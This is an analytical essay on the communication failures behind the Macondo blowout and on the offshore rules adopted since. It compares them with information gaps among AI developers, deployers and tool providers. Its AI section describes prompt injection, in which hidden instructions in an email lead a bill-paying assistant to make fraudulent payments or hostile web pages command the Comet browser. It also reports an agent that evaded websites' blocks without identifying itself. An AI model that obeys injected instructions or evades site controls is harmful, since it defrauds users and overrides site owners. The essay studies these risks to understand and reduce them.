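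Howard Duhon, an engineer, reviewed Hopkins's book in the Journal of Petroleum Technology article *Group Decision Making*. He recommended assuming that a barrier has failed until a test proves otherwise. This assumption would protect a crew even if nobody had told them about a bad cement test.

### What Turner and Vaughan add

The sociologist Barry Turner studied the period before a disaster, which he called the incubation period, when warning signs build up and people overlook or misunderstand them. In a 1976 paper he used the term "failure of foresight" for the breakdown of precautions that people had until then accepted as good enough. He identified seven features that such failures have in common:

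- rigid beliefs within an organisation
- decoy problems, which draw attention away from the real danger
- disregard for complaints from outsiders
- difficulties in handling information
- the involvement of people without the necessary expertise
- failure to comply with existing regulations
- a tendency to play down a danger as it emerges

In her master's thesis, *Organizational failures of foresight and Unawareness of Warning Signals* (2018), Valeria van de Logt applied Turner's list to Macondo and named rigid beliefs, information difficulties, non-compliance and playing down the danger as factors. Decoy problems were arguably a factor too, such as the mud losses that preoccupied BP's engineers and the leaking annular preventer that distracted the crew during the pressure test. Turner's list suggests that poor communication rarely causes a disaster without some of the other features.

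Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found on earlier flights that the rubber seals in the booster rockets worked badly in the cold. Because the seals had never failed completely, people came to treat the partial failures as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Hopkins saw something similar in the bladder effect, an explanation that made a warning seem to the crew like something to be expected.

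Vaughan also wrote about structural secrecy, in which an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy and specialised documents can keep people from understanding what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. The February test fits this description well, because the BP engineers who received the result did not know how to read it, and the expert who could have read it never saw it. The 13 April test fits less well, because Halliburton's staff reported other results to BP and left that one out.

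### Defences that relied on each other

Hopkins's main argument is that the defences at Macondo were not independent. If two independent defences each fail one time in ten, both will fail 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if the failure of one raises the other's chance of failing to one in two, both will fail 5 percent of the time.

Before the cement job, people accepted risks because they expected later defences to catch any problem. The engineers relied on the pressure test, and some of the men on the rig relied on the blowout preventer. After the engineers declared the job a success, people relied on the earlier defences instead. BP cancelled the cement log, the group running the pressure test looked for confirmation that the well was sealed, and the crew then monitored the well less carefully because it had "passed" twice. The blowout preventer depended on the crew noticing a kick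 early.

The preventer was also less reliable than the men seem to have assumed. Hopkins cites a New York Times report on a confidential study that Transocean commissioned in 2009. The study found 11 cases in which deepwater crews had lost control of a well and activated a blowout preventer, and the device worked in only six of them. The Deepwater Horizon's preventer also could not cut through the thick joints between sections of drill pipe, and these joints made up about a tenth of the pipe's length.

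This account complicates the argument about silos, because the mistaken conclusion that the cement job had gone well did spread widely among the companies. Hearing this without the doubts about it left people worse informed than if they had heard nothing.

Hopkins also took the engineers' decision tree for finishing the well as evidence of overconfidence. It shows the pressure tests in a plain box with a single arrow leading out, so there is no branch for a failed test. This is hard to reconcile with Morel's recollection that the tree included an instruction for the rig to contact Guide if the test failed.

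Hopkins may have overstated how little the men cared about the test. He argued that they saw it as almost redundant, but he also noted that they spent about three hours on a test that normally takes 45 minutes. Vidrine insisted on a second test and kept returning to the 1,400 psi reading. The men look more like they were struggling with a result they could not explain than treating the test as a formality.

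### Cost, training and regulation

Cost and time pressure are another possible explanation. Bonuses for BP's engineers and managers depended on meeting production and cost targets. BP also rewarded managers for reducing injuries. In 2010 it added a process safety measure for senior managers, but this counted leaks, especially gas leaks, which are a poor indicator of blowout risk during drilling.

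The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's committee found no specific case of anyone explicitly accepting a risk to save money, though it noted that such trade-offs are inherent in drilling. The judge went further and attributed several of BP's decisions to the pursuit of profit.

Hopkins thought the engineers saw a bad cement job as a commercial risk because they expected to find the fault and pay to repair it. That would have been reasonable only if someone could be relied on to detect the failure, so cost pressure and poor information made each other more dangerous. But cost pressure does not explain well why the group spent so long on the pressure test and still misread it.

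Poor training better explains the misreading of the negative pressure test. Neither BP nor Transocean had formally trained its people to run or interpret the test. BP engineering manager John Sprague testified that interpreting it required knowing the pressures, volumes and densities of the fluids, the pressure at the bottom of the well, and the dimensions of the well and pipe. Someone who understood these well could hardly have accepted the conflicting readings. But training alone would not have been enough, since Hafle recognised the contradiction and did nothing.

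Some critics put more weight on weak regulation. *Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout Disaster*, by the Berkeley-based Deepwater Horizon Study Group, quotes the group's first progress report, in which it blamed violations of the laws governing public resources and their oversight. The group traced the failures to decades of "organizational malfunction and shortsightedness" in its second progress report.

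The federal regulator approved BP's unusually deep cement plug in less than 90 minutes. Hopkins described an unhealthy mutual dependence in which the regulator trusted BP's engineers to know what was safe and the engineers took its approval as a sign that their plan was acceptable. A stricter regulator might have required a proper procedure for the pressure test, but its staff would not have been on the rig to read the gauges.

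Earl Boebert, who co-wrote a book on the blowout, told Engineer Live that the disaster's one lesson was the danger of neglecting engineering discipline, including reviews, testing and the management of changes. This overlaps with the argument about silos, since reviews are one of the main ways engineers share their doubts with other people.

Other writers have argued that deepwater drilling is so complex that an accident like Macondo was bound to happen. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable however well people manage them. But Perrow thought bad decisions by executives were a more likely cause of Macondo. Hopkins added that the failures happened one after another, with plenty of time for people to decide differently.

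### The problem of hindsight

Investigators knew which test results and emails mattered because they knew that the well had blown out. Before the blowout, the people involved had to pick them out from everything else they received. Transocean alone had so many well-control events in a year that an advisory about each of them would have made the one about Sedco 711 hard to notice. Duhon thought that many of the decisions at Macondo looked like errors only in hindsight and had made sense to people at the time.

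Some of the criticism does not depend on hindsight, because people wrote the warnings down before the blowout. Cunningham warned Morel about foamed cement in March, and Transocean wrote on 14 April that tested barriers can fail. It is much harder to show that anyone could have foreseen how the cement, the pressure test and the monitoring would fail together.

Every investigation also began with a well that had blown out. Judging how dangerous silos are would require comparing Macondo with wells where companies shared just as little information and nothing went wrong. In 2012 the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's committee noted that American offshore drilling had nothing like the confidential system airline crews use to report near misses. Members of the Society of Petroleum Engineers told the committee that drilling companies were generally unwilling to publicise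 their errors, partly because they feared liability.

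## Offshore rules since 2010 on what operators and contractors must share

Offshore operators in the United States must now get the federal regulator's approval for their criteria for passing a negative pressure test. At Macondo, nobody had written such criteria down. Operators must also tell contractors about known hazards and have a plan for monitoring live data from the well. None of these rules requires a cementing company to report a failed laboratory test to the operator. There is very little evidence on whether people on rigs now get more of the information they need.

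After the spill, the Interior Department split offshore regulation between a leasing bureau and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which wrote most of the rules discussed here. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the department merged the two bureaus back together in July 2026 as the Marine Minerals Administration. Former investigators had warned that a merger could weaken safety oversight.

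| Gap at Macondo | Later measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No written pass criteria for the pressure test | Regulator approves procedure and criteria in advance | Federal rule |
| Displacement plan that changed until the last day | Regulator approves a step-by-step procedure | Federal rule |
| Nobody ashore watching for a kick | Monitoring plan with qualified staff | Federal rule, loosened in 2019 |
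| Rig crew unaware of the cement's risks | Operator tells contractors about known hazards | Federal rule |
| Bridging document that left out the well | Well construction interface document | Industry guidance |
| Weak review of the cement design | API Standard 65-2 | Industry standard that operators must address in drilling applications |
| Halliburton's silence about failed foam tests | No direct counterpart | None |

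### Pressure tests and displacements

An interim rule in October 2010 set the first federal requirement for negative pressure tests and applied it to all wells. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012) limited the requirement to wells with a blowout preventer on the seafloor, as at Macondo, and wells with a mudline suspension system, in which the seafloor carries the weight of the casing.

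The current wording is in *Well Operations and Equipment* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An operator must submit its test procedure and success criteria with its permit application and get approval to change either. It must "immediately investigate" any sign of a failed test, such as pressure build-up or flow. If the investigation confirms a failure, the operator must correct the problem, notify the regulator's district manager at once and get approval for the retest.

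Under today's rule, the returning drill pipe pressure at Macondo would have counted as a sign of failure, and Vidrine could have cited the rule to support his doubts.

But the operator still decides whether its investigation has confirmed a failure. A crew that explained away the pressure today, as the men at Macondo did, would believe it had nothing to report. The operator must document every test result, but the regulator sees most of those records only on request or after the work has ended. The rule also does not require anyone ashore to look at the readings before the crew continues.

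A separate rule covers displacements. Before replacing heavy mud in a way that leaves a well underbalanced, the operator must explain its reasons to the regulator and get approval for detailed written steps. These have to cover:

- the barriers in place for each path the oil or gas could take
- the tests of those barriers
- the use of the blowout preventer during the displacement
- the monitoring of fluid volumes and rates into and out of the well

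This requirement resembles the advisory Transocean posted on 5 April 2010. To write a plan for comparing volumes, someone would have had to consider how the crew could detect a kick while sending returning fluid overboard. Unlike the advisory, the rule does not mention the pressures to expect at each stage.

Approval by the regulator also does not ensure that the driller sees the procedure. Operators must instruct personnel about possible hazards before well operations and post a well-control plan on the rig floor. That plan covers the blowout preventer and each person's duties in an emergency, but the rule does not require it to include the pass criteria for the pressure test.

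### Live data and who watches it

BSEE's 2016 well control rule required operators of deepwater wells to be able to monitor live data onshore. The 2019 revision removed the references to shore. The eCFR text in force in July 2026 requires operators to use an automatic system to record data on the blowout preventer's controls, the fluid circulating in the well and conditions downhole. Operators must also transmit the data and "have the capability to monitor" them with qualified people, following a written plan.

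BP arguably could already monitor the well from shore in 2010, since its Houston offices received Sperry Drilling's readings. The rule's useful addition is the monitoring plan, which must describe the monitoring staff's qualifications, how they will communicate with the rig, and what happens if the connection fails. An operator that writes a good plan will have someone watching who knows whom to call. But BSEE does not have to approve the plan in advance, and the rule does not require the operator to send the data to the drilling contractor's onshore staff, who received none at Macondo.

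BSEE revised the well control rule again in 2023. It said the 2019 version had weakened some safety provisions, and it reversed or changed some of them. The revision dealt mainly with blowout preventers and did not change the wording on negative pressure tests or live data.

In February 2026 BSEE proposed to relax parts of the 2023 rule. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start analysing a blowout preventer failure, and would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if the reports already went to a designated third party. The 90-day limit was still in the regulations on 10 July. Another 2026 proposal, from the Interior Department, would change how blowout preventers are monitored on Arctic exploration wells. Neither proposal concerns the pressure test.

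Operators can also ask permission to depart from the rules. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, cites reporting that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the well control rule by May 2019. The number does not measure how many waivers mattered for safety, but it is a reason not to assume that every rig followed the rule as published.

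### What operators must tell contractors

A safety and environmental management system (SEMS) is a company's written programme for finding and controlling hazards. Federal rules made these systems compulsory after Macondo. BSEE's predecessor wrote in the Federal Register that it intended to hold the operator accountable for a facility's overall safety, including whether contractors had suitable safety policies.

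Federal rules in the eCFR require an operator and each contractor to document an agreement on safety and environmental practices before the contractor starts work. The operator must also check that the contractor's workers have the necessary skills and understand their duties. BP and Transocean's 2008 bridging document, which was mostly about personal safety, might well have satisfied the requirement for a documented agreement.

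Two further duties relate more closely to what went wrong at Macondo. Operators must tell contractors about "any known hazards" at the facility. Before changed work begins, they must also inform and train the people whose work the change will affect. Had these rules applied in April 2010, BP would have found it harder to defend its failure to tell Transocean about the cement's risks. Much would still have depended on whether BP considered a poor cement job a hazard and not just an expense. The rule's examples of hazards range from fires and explosions to slips, trips and lifting accidents.

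The duty to disclose hazards also applies only to operators, who must inform their contractors. This duty would not have required Halliburton to tell BP about its foam tests.

Everyone on a facility must have the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Others must comply at once, and work can restart only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed. Someone must record that decision in writing. The operator must also make sure everyone knows who holds this authority and who is in charge of each operation, including after a handover. Clear lines of authority would have been useful at Macondo, where BP and Transocean later disagreed about who had approved the pressure test. Stop-work authority would have made less difference, since the men did not think they were in danger.

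BSEE has not amended the provisions on contractors and stop-work authority since 2013. Its 2025 regulatory agenda included a "SEMS III" rule to adopt a newer edition of API Recommended Practice 75, the industry's guide to safety and environmental management systems (BSEE, 2025). In June 2026, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (BSEE, 2026) updated a range of industry standards in the agency's regulations. BSEE amended the sections on auditing management systems the same day.

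### The well construction interface document

The industry responded most directly to the Macondo bridging document with API's *Well Construction Interface Document Guidelines* (2013), known as Bulletin 97. According to *Offshore* magazine's *API issues new well construction interface bulletin* (2013), it was one of several standards that resulted from the blowout.

A well construction interface document has two main parts. The first connects the operator's management system with the drilling contractor's safe work practices, and the second covers the plan for the particular well. The bulletin also has a section on acknowledging the document. In *Pryor Trust Fatal Gas Well Blowout and Fire*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that such a document contain at least a bridging document and a well plan specifying the barriers and how to manage them.

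The second part is the main difference from Macondo, where the bridging document did not cover the well's barriers. API did not intend the new document to repeat the health and safety material in an ordinary bridging document, so a rig may have both. A well plan that included the barriers would have given Transocean a reason to ask how BP knew the cement was good.

API's bulletin is written for the operator and the drilling contractor, so a cementing company's doubts would reach the crew only if the operator included them. The bulletin is also guidance, and the federal rule on contractor agreements requires a document on safety practices but does not mention a well plan. The bulletin's current status is unclear, since the standards seller Intertek lists it as withdrawn in February 2024 while GlobalSpec lists it as active.

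Drilling contractors have a legal reason to be wary of detailed bridging documents. *Bridging Documents*, a 2015 presentation by the International Association of Drilling Contractors, discussed how these documents could add to a contractor's contractual risk and expand its standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of it. A contractor that formally acknowledges a well's barriers may find it harder to argue later that the operator was responsible for the well design. That could encourage lawyers to keep the documents vague.

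The best argument for the interface document is the January 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, which killed five workers at a site that had no such document. In its *Status Change Summary* on a recommendation to API, the Chemical Safety Board found that this lack had probably contributed to both companies' failure to analyse hazards and manage changes as the work departed from the plan. Bulletin 97 applied only offshore, and the Board thought the accident might have been prevented if the bulletin had also covered onshore wells. API has since published an onshore version, Recommended Practice 97L. The accident does not show how well the document works on rigs that use it.

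### The cementing standard

API's Standard 65-2, *Isolating Potential Flow Zones During Well Construction*, covers the barriers and cementing practices that stop oil and gas from moving up a well, including slurry design, laboratory testing, centralizers and clearing mud from the annulus. API published the second edition in December 2010. Federal rules require an operator to explain in its drilling application how it evaluated the standard's practices, and to identify the barriers and cementing practices it will use for each casing string.

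The required explanation makes the operator's engineers think about the cement before drilling starts. At Macondo, however, the last two foam tests and the decision to use six centralizers came in the week before the cement job. The explanation goes to the regulator, and the rule does not require the cementing company or the operator to show the drill crew the laboratory results.

### Can the regulator hold contractors responsible?

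In October 2011 BSEE issued violation notices over Macondo to Transocean and Halliburton as well as BP. The regulator had never before cited a contractor that was not the well's operator. It relied on a regulation that makes both the operator and "the person actually performing the activity" responsible for compliance.

Two federal courts later rejected this approach. In *Island Operating Co. v. Jewell* (2016), a district court in Louisiana held that BSEE could not issue such notices to a contractor. In *United States v. Moss* (2017), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of criminal charges against contractors under the offshore leasing law. The charges followed a 2012 explosion that killed three workers on a platform owned by Black Elk Energy. The court found that the regulations placed their duties on leaseholders and operators, and that shared responsibility for compliance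 was a civil concept that could not support a criminal charge.

The *Moss* ruling was based on how the regulations were written, so it did not settle whether BSEE could rewrite them to cover contractors explicitly. In the February 2026 Federal Register proposal, BSEE still described its regulations as generally applying to the person performing the activity. Contractors also remain liable under other laws, such as the Clean Water Act.

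The argument for making contractors directly responsible is that they often know things the operator does not. Halliburton had the foam results, and its indemnity shifted most of the cost of a blowout to BP. A legal duty to disclose failed tests would have given Halliburton a reason to report them that did not depend on BP. The usual objection is that a single accountable operator is clearer, and that if companies share the duty, each could assume another has dealt with the problem. This risk is real, since BP and Transocean both made that assumption about the abandonment plan. But a narrow duty to report failed tests would still let the operator decide what to do about them.

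### How little is known about the results

In 2023 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the changes since Macondo in *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk in the U.S. Gulf of Mexico*. The committee judged that the industry had improved its risk management overall, but unevenly. Contractors make up about 80 percent of the workers on rigs, so rules addressed to the operator reach most of them only through contracts and the operator's supervision.

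None of this evidence shows whether a driller today is more likely to hear about a doubtful cement job. The absence of another blowout on the scale of Macondo is weak evidence of better communication, because such accidents were already rare and equipment rules changed at the same time. The records that operators must keep, which include contractors' injuries, training and safety agreements, are also poorly suited to the question. An independent auditor examines each management system every three years, but can confirm that a company has a procedure for telling contractors about hazards without learning whether a particular warning reached the rig floor in time.

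The regulator could find out more by asking operators for the results of every negative pressure test and for their live-monitoring data, then comparing these with what the drill crew and mudloggers knew when they made their decisions. Near misses would be especially useful, because the regulator would not have to wait for another blowout to see whether a warning reached the people who needed it.

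## What AI developers, deployers and tool providers each know

AI products, like offshore wells, often depend on several companies that each know something different about the risks. A model developer trains an AI model, a deployer uses it in a product, and a tool provider supplies software that the model can call, for instance to send an email or make a payment. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that developers publish more about what their models can do than about how the models fail, and that about one tool description in ten did not match the tool's code. These gaps resemble the ones at Macondo, but no company in an AI supply chain has quite the same position as BP had as the well's operator.

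*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the Challenger disaster, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. It argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, so good test results for an AI model cannot show that the product built on it is safe. *The BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Lewis, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, links some of the poor communication at Macondo to oil companies' reliance on bought-in expertise. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of Macondo with AI supply chains, so the parallel is new and untested.

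### An assistant that pays bills

Suppose a bookkeeping firm offers its customers an assistant that pays their bills. The firm rents a model from a developer and connects it to the customers' email accounts and to a payment company's software. When an invoice arrives, the assistant reads the email, chooses the payment tool, and sends it the payee, amount and date.

The firm might make these connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools. Each MCP tool has a name, a list of the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to choose a tool. The model cannot see the tool's code while it plans, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. MCP does not check that the description is true.

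| Party | What it knows | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Results of its own tests, known failures, and when and how the model changes | Which tools the deployer has connected, what the assistant may do without approval, and what goes wrong in use |
| Deployer (the bookkeeping firm) | The assistant's instructions and permissions, who its users are, and any complaints or wrong payments | Unpublished test results, the reasons for a change in the model's behaviour, and often the tool's code |
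| Tool provider (the payment company) | The software's side effects, its known flaws and coming changes | What the customer asked for, whether a person approved the payment, and how the model understood the description |

The firm may need information from all three parties to estimate a single risk. Criminals can hide instructions for an AI system in an email or a web page, an attack called prompt injection. The number of fraudulent payments to expect in a year is roughly:

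fraudulent payments = hostile emails × share the model obeys × share of those payments the tool lets through

To use invented numbers, if the customers receive 2,000 such emails a year, the model follows the instructions in 1 percent of them and the payment tool lets through half of the resulting payments, the firm should expect 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10 fraudulent payments a year. The bookkeeping firm is best placed to count the emails, the developer to measure how often the model follows them, and the payment company to say how many bad payments its checks would stop. If the firm assumes that the payment company stops every fraudulent payment, it will expect no fraud. BP's engineers similarly accepted risks in the cement job because they expected the pressure test to reveal a failure.

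The developer is closest to Halliburton, because it tests a component in its own laboratory and the buyer may not know how to judge the results. The bookkeeping firm is closest to BP, because it chooses the components and decides what the assistant may do. The payment company has something in common with Transocean, which according to BP modified the blowout preventer several times without saying so.

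Real supply chains can be more complicated. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists six roles, including the companies that supply data and computing infrastructure. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safeguards and specialised knowledge. None of them necessarily sees the whole chain. In other products, one company fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and runs the product.

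### What developers publish about their models

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property or the model's security.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclosed. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point, on subjects from training data to incident handling. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, partly using an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

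The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall is weak evidence that developers became more secretive, because some criteria were stricter and only nine indicators were the same as the year before. The results for individual indicators are more informative.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good results on capabilities help to sell a model, while results on risks could help someone sue the company.

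The bookkeeping firm would also want to know when the model changes. All 13 companies published a change log, but six did not disclose a protocol for naming versions and retiring old ones. A customer of one of those six could read that the model had changed and still have trouble confirming that it was using the version it had tested.

Companies did better at giving advice, earning on average 75 percent of the available points for disclosing safeguards that deployers could use and explaining how to use the model responsibly. A developer can recommend safeguards without revealing how often its model fails, so the bookkeeping firm might learn that it should require approval for large payments but not how much it relies on that approval to catch the model's mistakes.

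The index covers only public information, so it leaves out test results that a large customer may get privately under its contract, much as BP received laboratory reports that Halliburton did not publish. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as those that serve both businesses and consumers. One explanation the researchers offer is that business customers take on some of a model's risk and therefore ask for more assurance. If so, customers can improve disclosure by demanding it, which is one reason to think that BP could have got more information from Halliburton by insisting.

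Information also fails to get back to the developer. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the index, disclosed that they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what purposes. A developer in that position might never learn that its model had paid the wrong supplier.

The information developers publish can be hard to piece together. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI documented GPT-3 in a long research paper, then used a mixture of system cards (reports on a system's tests and risks), launch posts and web pages for its later models. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the model, its instructions, its tools or an update to the live system.

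### Changes that developers do not point out

Halliburton emailed BP the results of a failed foam test without saying that the test had failed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for similar omissions in developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks and to act on the results. Most of these promises would matter little to a bookkeeping firm that uses AI, but the study is a rare measurement of how openly developers announce changes to these documents.

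Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment required, for instance who had to act or when. He then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement, would tell a reader about it:

silent revision rate = material changes the account does not identify ÷ all material changes

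Thirty percent of the traced changes were missing from the developer's account, and another 34 percent appeared there only in general terms. Three quarters of all the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Of these, 70 percent were missing or described only in general terms, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The pattern fits research on organisations whose public image diverges from their practice better than it fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, which Zhu considered as an explanation. Structural secrecy could explain why some changes are missing from a change log, because the people who write the log may not know about everything their colleagues changed. But it doesn't explain why weakenings are missing more often than other changes. The pattern does not show that anyone hid a particular change.

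An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows one by one. No second person coded the documents independently. Repeated runs of the AI system gave mostly the same results, which shows that the method is consistent but not that its judgements are correct. The finding with the clearest practical use is that Anthropic published marked-up copies of its framework for five revisions. Readers can see every change in the text of these copies, but they still have to work out which changes matter.

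### Products built on other companies' models

An AI agent is a system that uses a model and a set of tools to carry out tasks with limited supervision, like the bookkeeping firm's assistant. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public sources up to the end of 2025 and without testing the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

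Eight of the 45 items covered safety, evaluation and social impact, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 entries (56 percent). The figure was 66 percent for agents that businesses configure for their own work and 44 percent for chat assistants. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Some of the missing information may exist privately.

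Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a deployer could often read the developer's tests of the underlying model. But only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies that make these four also train the underlying models.

Tests of a model alone cannot show how an agent will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. A developer might find that its model rarely obeys hidden instructions in a plain conversation, but the bookkeeping firm's assistant uses that model to read thousands of strangers' emails and can spend money. Halliburton's laboratory had a similar problem because it could not test foamed cement at the pressure in the well.

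HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents that run on OpenAI's models, is an example of how knowledge is divided among companies. The platform requires a person to approve actions by default, but customers can set up agents that respond to events without approval. HubSpot disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into the system, but not the firm's methods or findings. Staufer and colleagues describe a finished agent of this kind as the joint product of the platform and the business customer. The customer has no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform cannot foresee every use.

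Deployers may also lack the means to notice a problem or stop the agent. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. A firm using one of these twelve might find out about a wrong payment only when a customer complained. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way for a user to stop them.

### What tool descriptions leave out

Faults in tools matter more as agents do more than look things up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified about 177,000 MCP tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a summary in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

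Shi and colleagues checked 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to a model. They counted a description as inconsistent in either of two situations:

- the tool's claimed function differs from what the code does
- the code has an effect that the description does not declare

Their example of an undeclared effect is a weather tool that also stores the cities a user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A bookkeeping firm might similarly connect a tool that is described as checking an invoice but also marks it as approved.

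The researchers had a language model compare each tool's description with its code. Models tend to go along with the way a question is framed, so the researchers asked it once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, and had it resolve any disagreement between its two answers. They found inconsistencies in 9.93 percent of the tools, or about 1,900.

That number probably overstates the danger to a careful deployer. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the faulty tools, and the most common fault was a description that overstated what the tool could do. A model that calls such a tool will often just fail at its task. The number also includes honest mistakes, such as a description that nobody updated when the code changed. A payment company's official tool is probably better than the average tool in a public collection, though the study does not test this.

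*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers (32 percent) gave wrong meanings for some of their tools' inputs. If a description says that a payment tool takes amounts in cents but the code reads them as dollars, an AI agent will pay 100 times too much. Another 3,093 servers did not describe what their tools send back, so an agent might not be able to tell a completed payment from a rejected one.

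Deployers add to the risk when they let tools change without review. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups and found that 409 (15.4 percent) either did not fix the version of a tool package or gave the agent broad permission in advance to run commands. Without a fixed version, the tool provider's next update can reach the agent before the deployer has reviewed it. The study counts the two problems together, and these setups have not necessarily caused any harm.

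A tool may also depend on other software that the deployer doesn't know about. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) mapped the dependencies of 1.43 million agent skills, which are reusable packages for teaching an agent to do a task. Skills often rely on other skills, packages and online services without listing them, so a risky component can reach a user even if the deployer has read the skill's description.

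### Cases that resemble the failures at Macondo

Some of the five kinds of information failure at Macondo have documented counterparts in AI and other automated systems.

The 737 MAX is the clearest case of information not reaching the people who needed it, although it did not involve a modern AI model. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. The system differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, but nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A deployer could make the same mistake by trusting a model because it had worked well in a different product.

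A much less serious example involves Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Staufer and colleagues recount that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's website. The internet company Cloudflare separately reported that Perplexity had used undeclared web crawlers that evaded websites' blocks. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. Whoever is right, website owners cannot apply their rules for agents to visitors they do not recognise as agents.

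Developers have also changed safety documents without flagging the changes. Zhu found nine cases in which they had put the new text at the same web address or under the same version label as the old one. Two people could have downloaded different documents with the same name and not known it. There is no evidence that this led to an accident.

Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare case that parallels the misreading of the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. The developers of a system for finding the patients who most needed extra care used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a measure of need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated how ill they were. The developers had been worried about bias and knew which measure they had chosen, but they misunderstood what it meant.

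Security researchers also discovered in 2025 that hostile web pages could give Comet commands. This serious weakness counts as an information silo only if someone in the supply chain already knew about it and did not tell the people who needed to know. The discovery alone does not show that. The accounts of Comet and the safety documents rely on public information, while the Macondo investigators had internal emails and sworn testimony, so they could say much more about who knew what.

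### Where the comparison fails

Halliburton's Gagliano worked in BP's building and knew which well his cement was for. The developer of a popular AI model, by contrast, could have millions of deployers and may not know who most of them are. It cannot discuss a bad test result with each of them, and if it sends every result to everyone, many deployers will overlook the important ones, as the Chemical Safety Board warned about safety advisories. Because most of the leading agents run on three families of models, a good warning from one developer could protect many products, though a fault it missed could affect just as many.

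With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no contract with the deployer and no way to reach it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosts more than two million. It also cites research that found people often keep poor records of which models and software a system depends on. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a notice, but it has no list of customers to contact. In return, the deployer can test its own copy as much as it likes, and nobody else can change that copy.

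A developer can change a model it hosts after the deployer has finished testing it, whereas Halliburton could not alter the cement once it was in the well. Notice of changes therefore matters more in AI than it did at Macondo, where the crew needed to know about one fixed recipe. But a developer can also withdraw a bad update within hours, which was impossible with the cement.

The largest difference is that BP was in charge of the whole job at Macondo, while no single company controls an AI supply chain from end to end. Deployers choose how to use a model, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) adds that developers have expertise, testing resources and bargaining power that the companies building on their models typically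 cannot match. BP had the power to demand Halliburton's test results but did not use it, whereas a ten-person bookkeeping firm that asked a large developer for unpublished results might get no answer.

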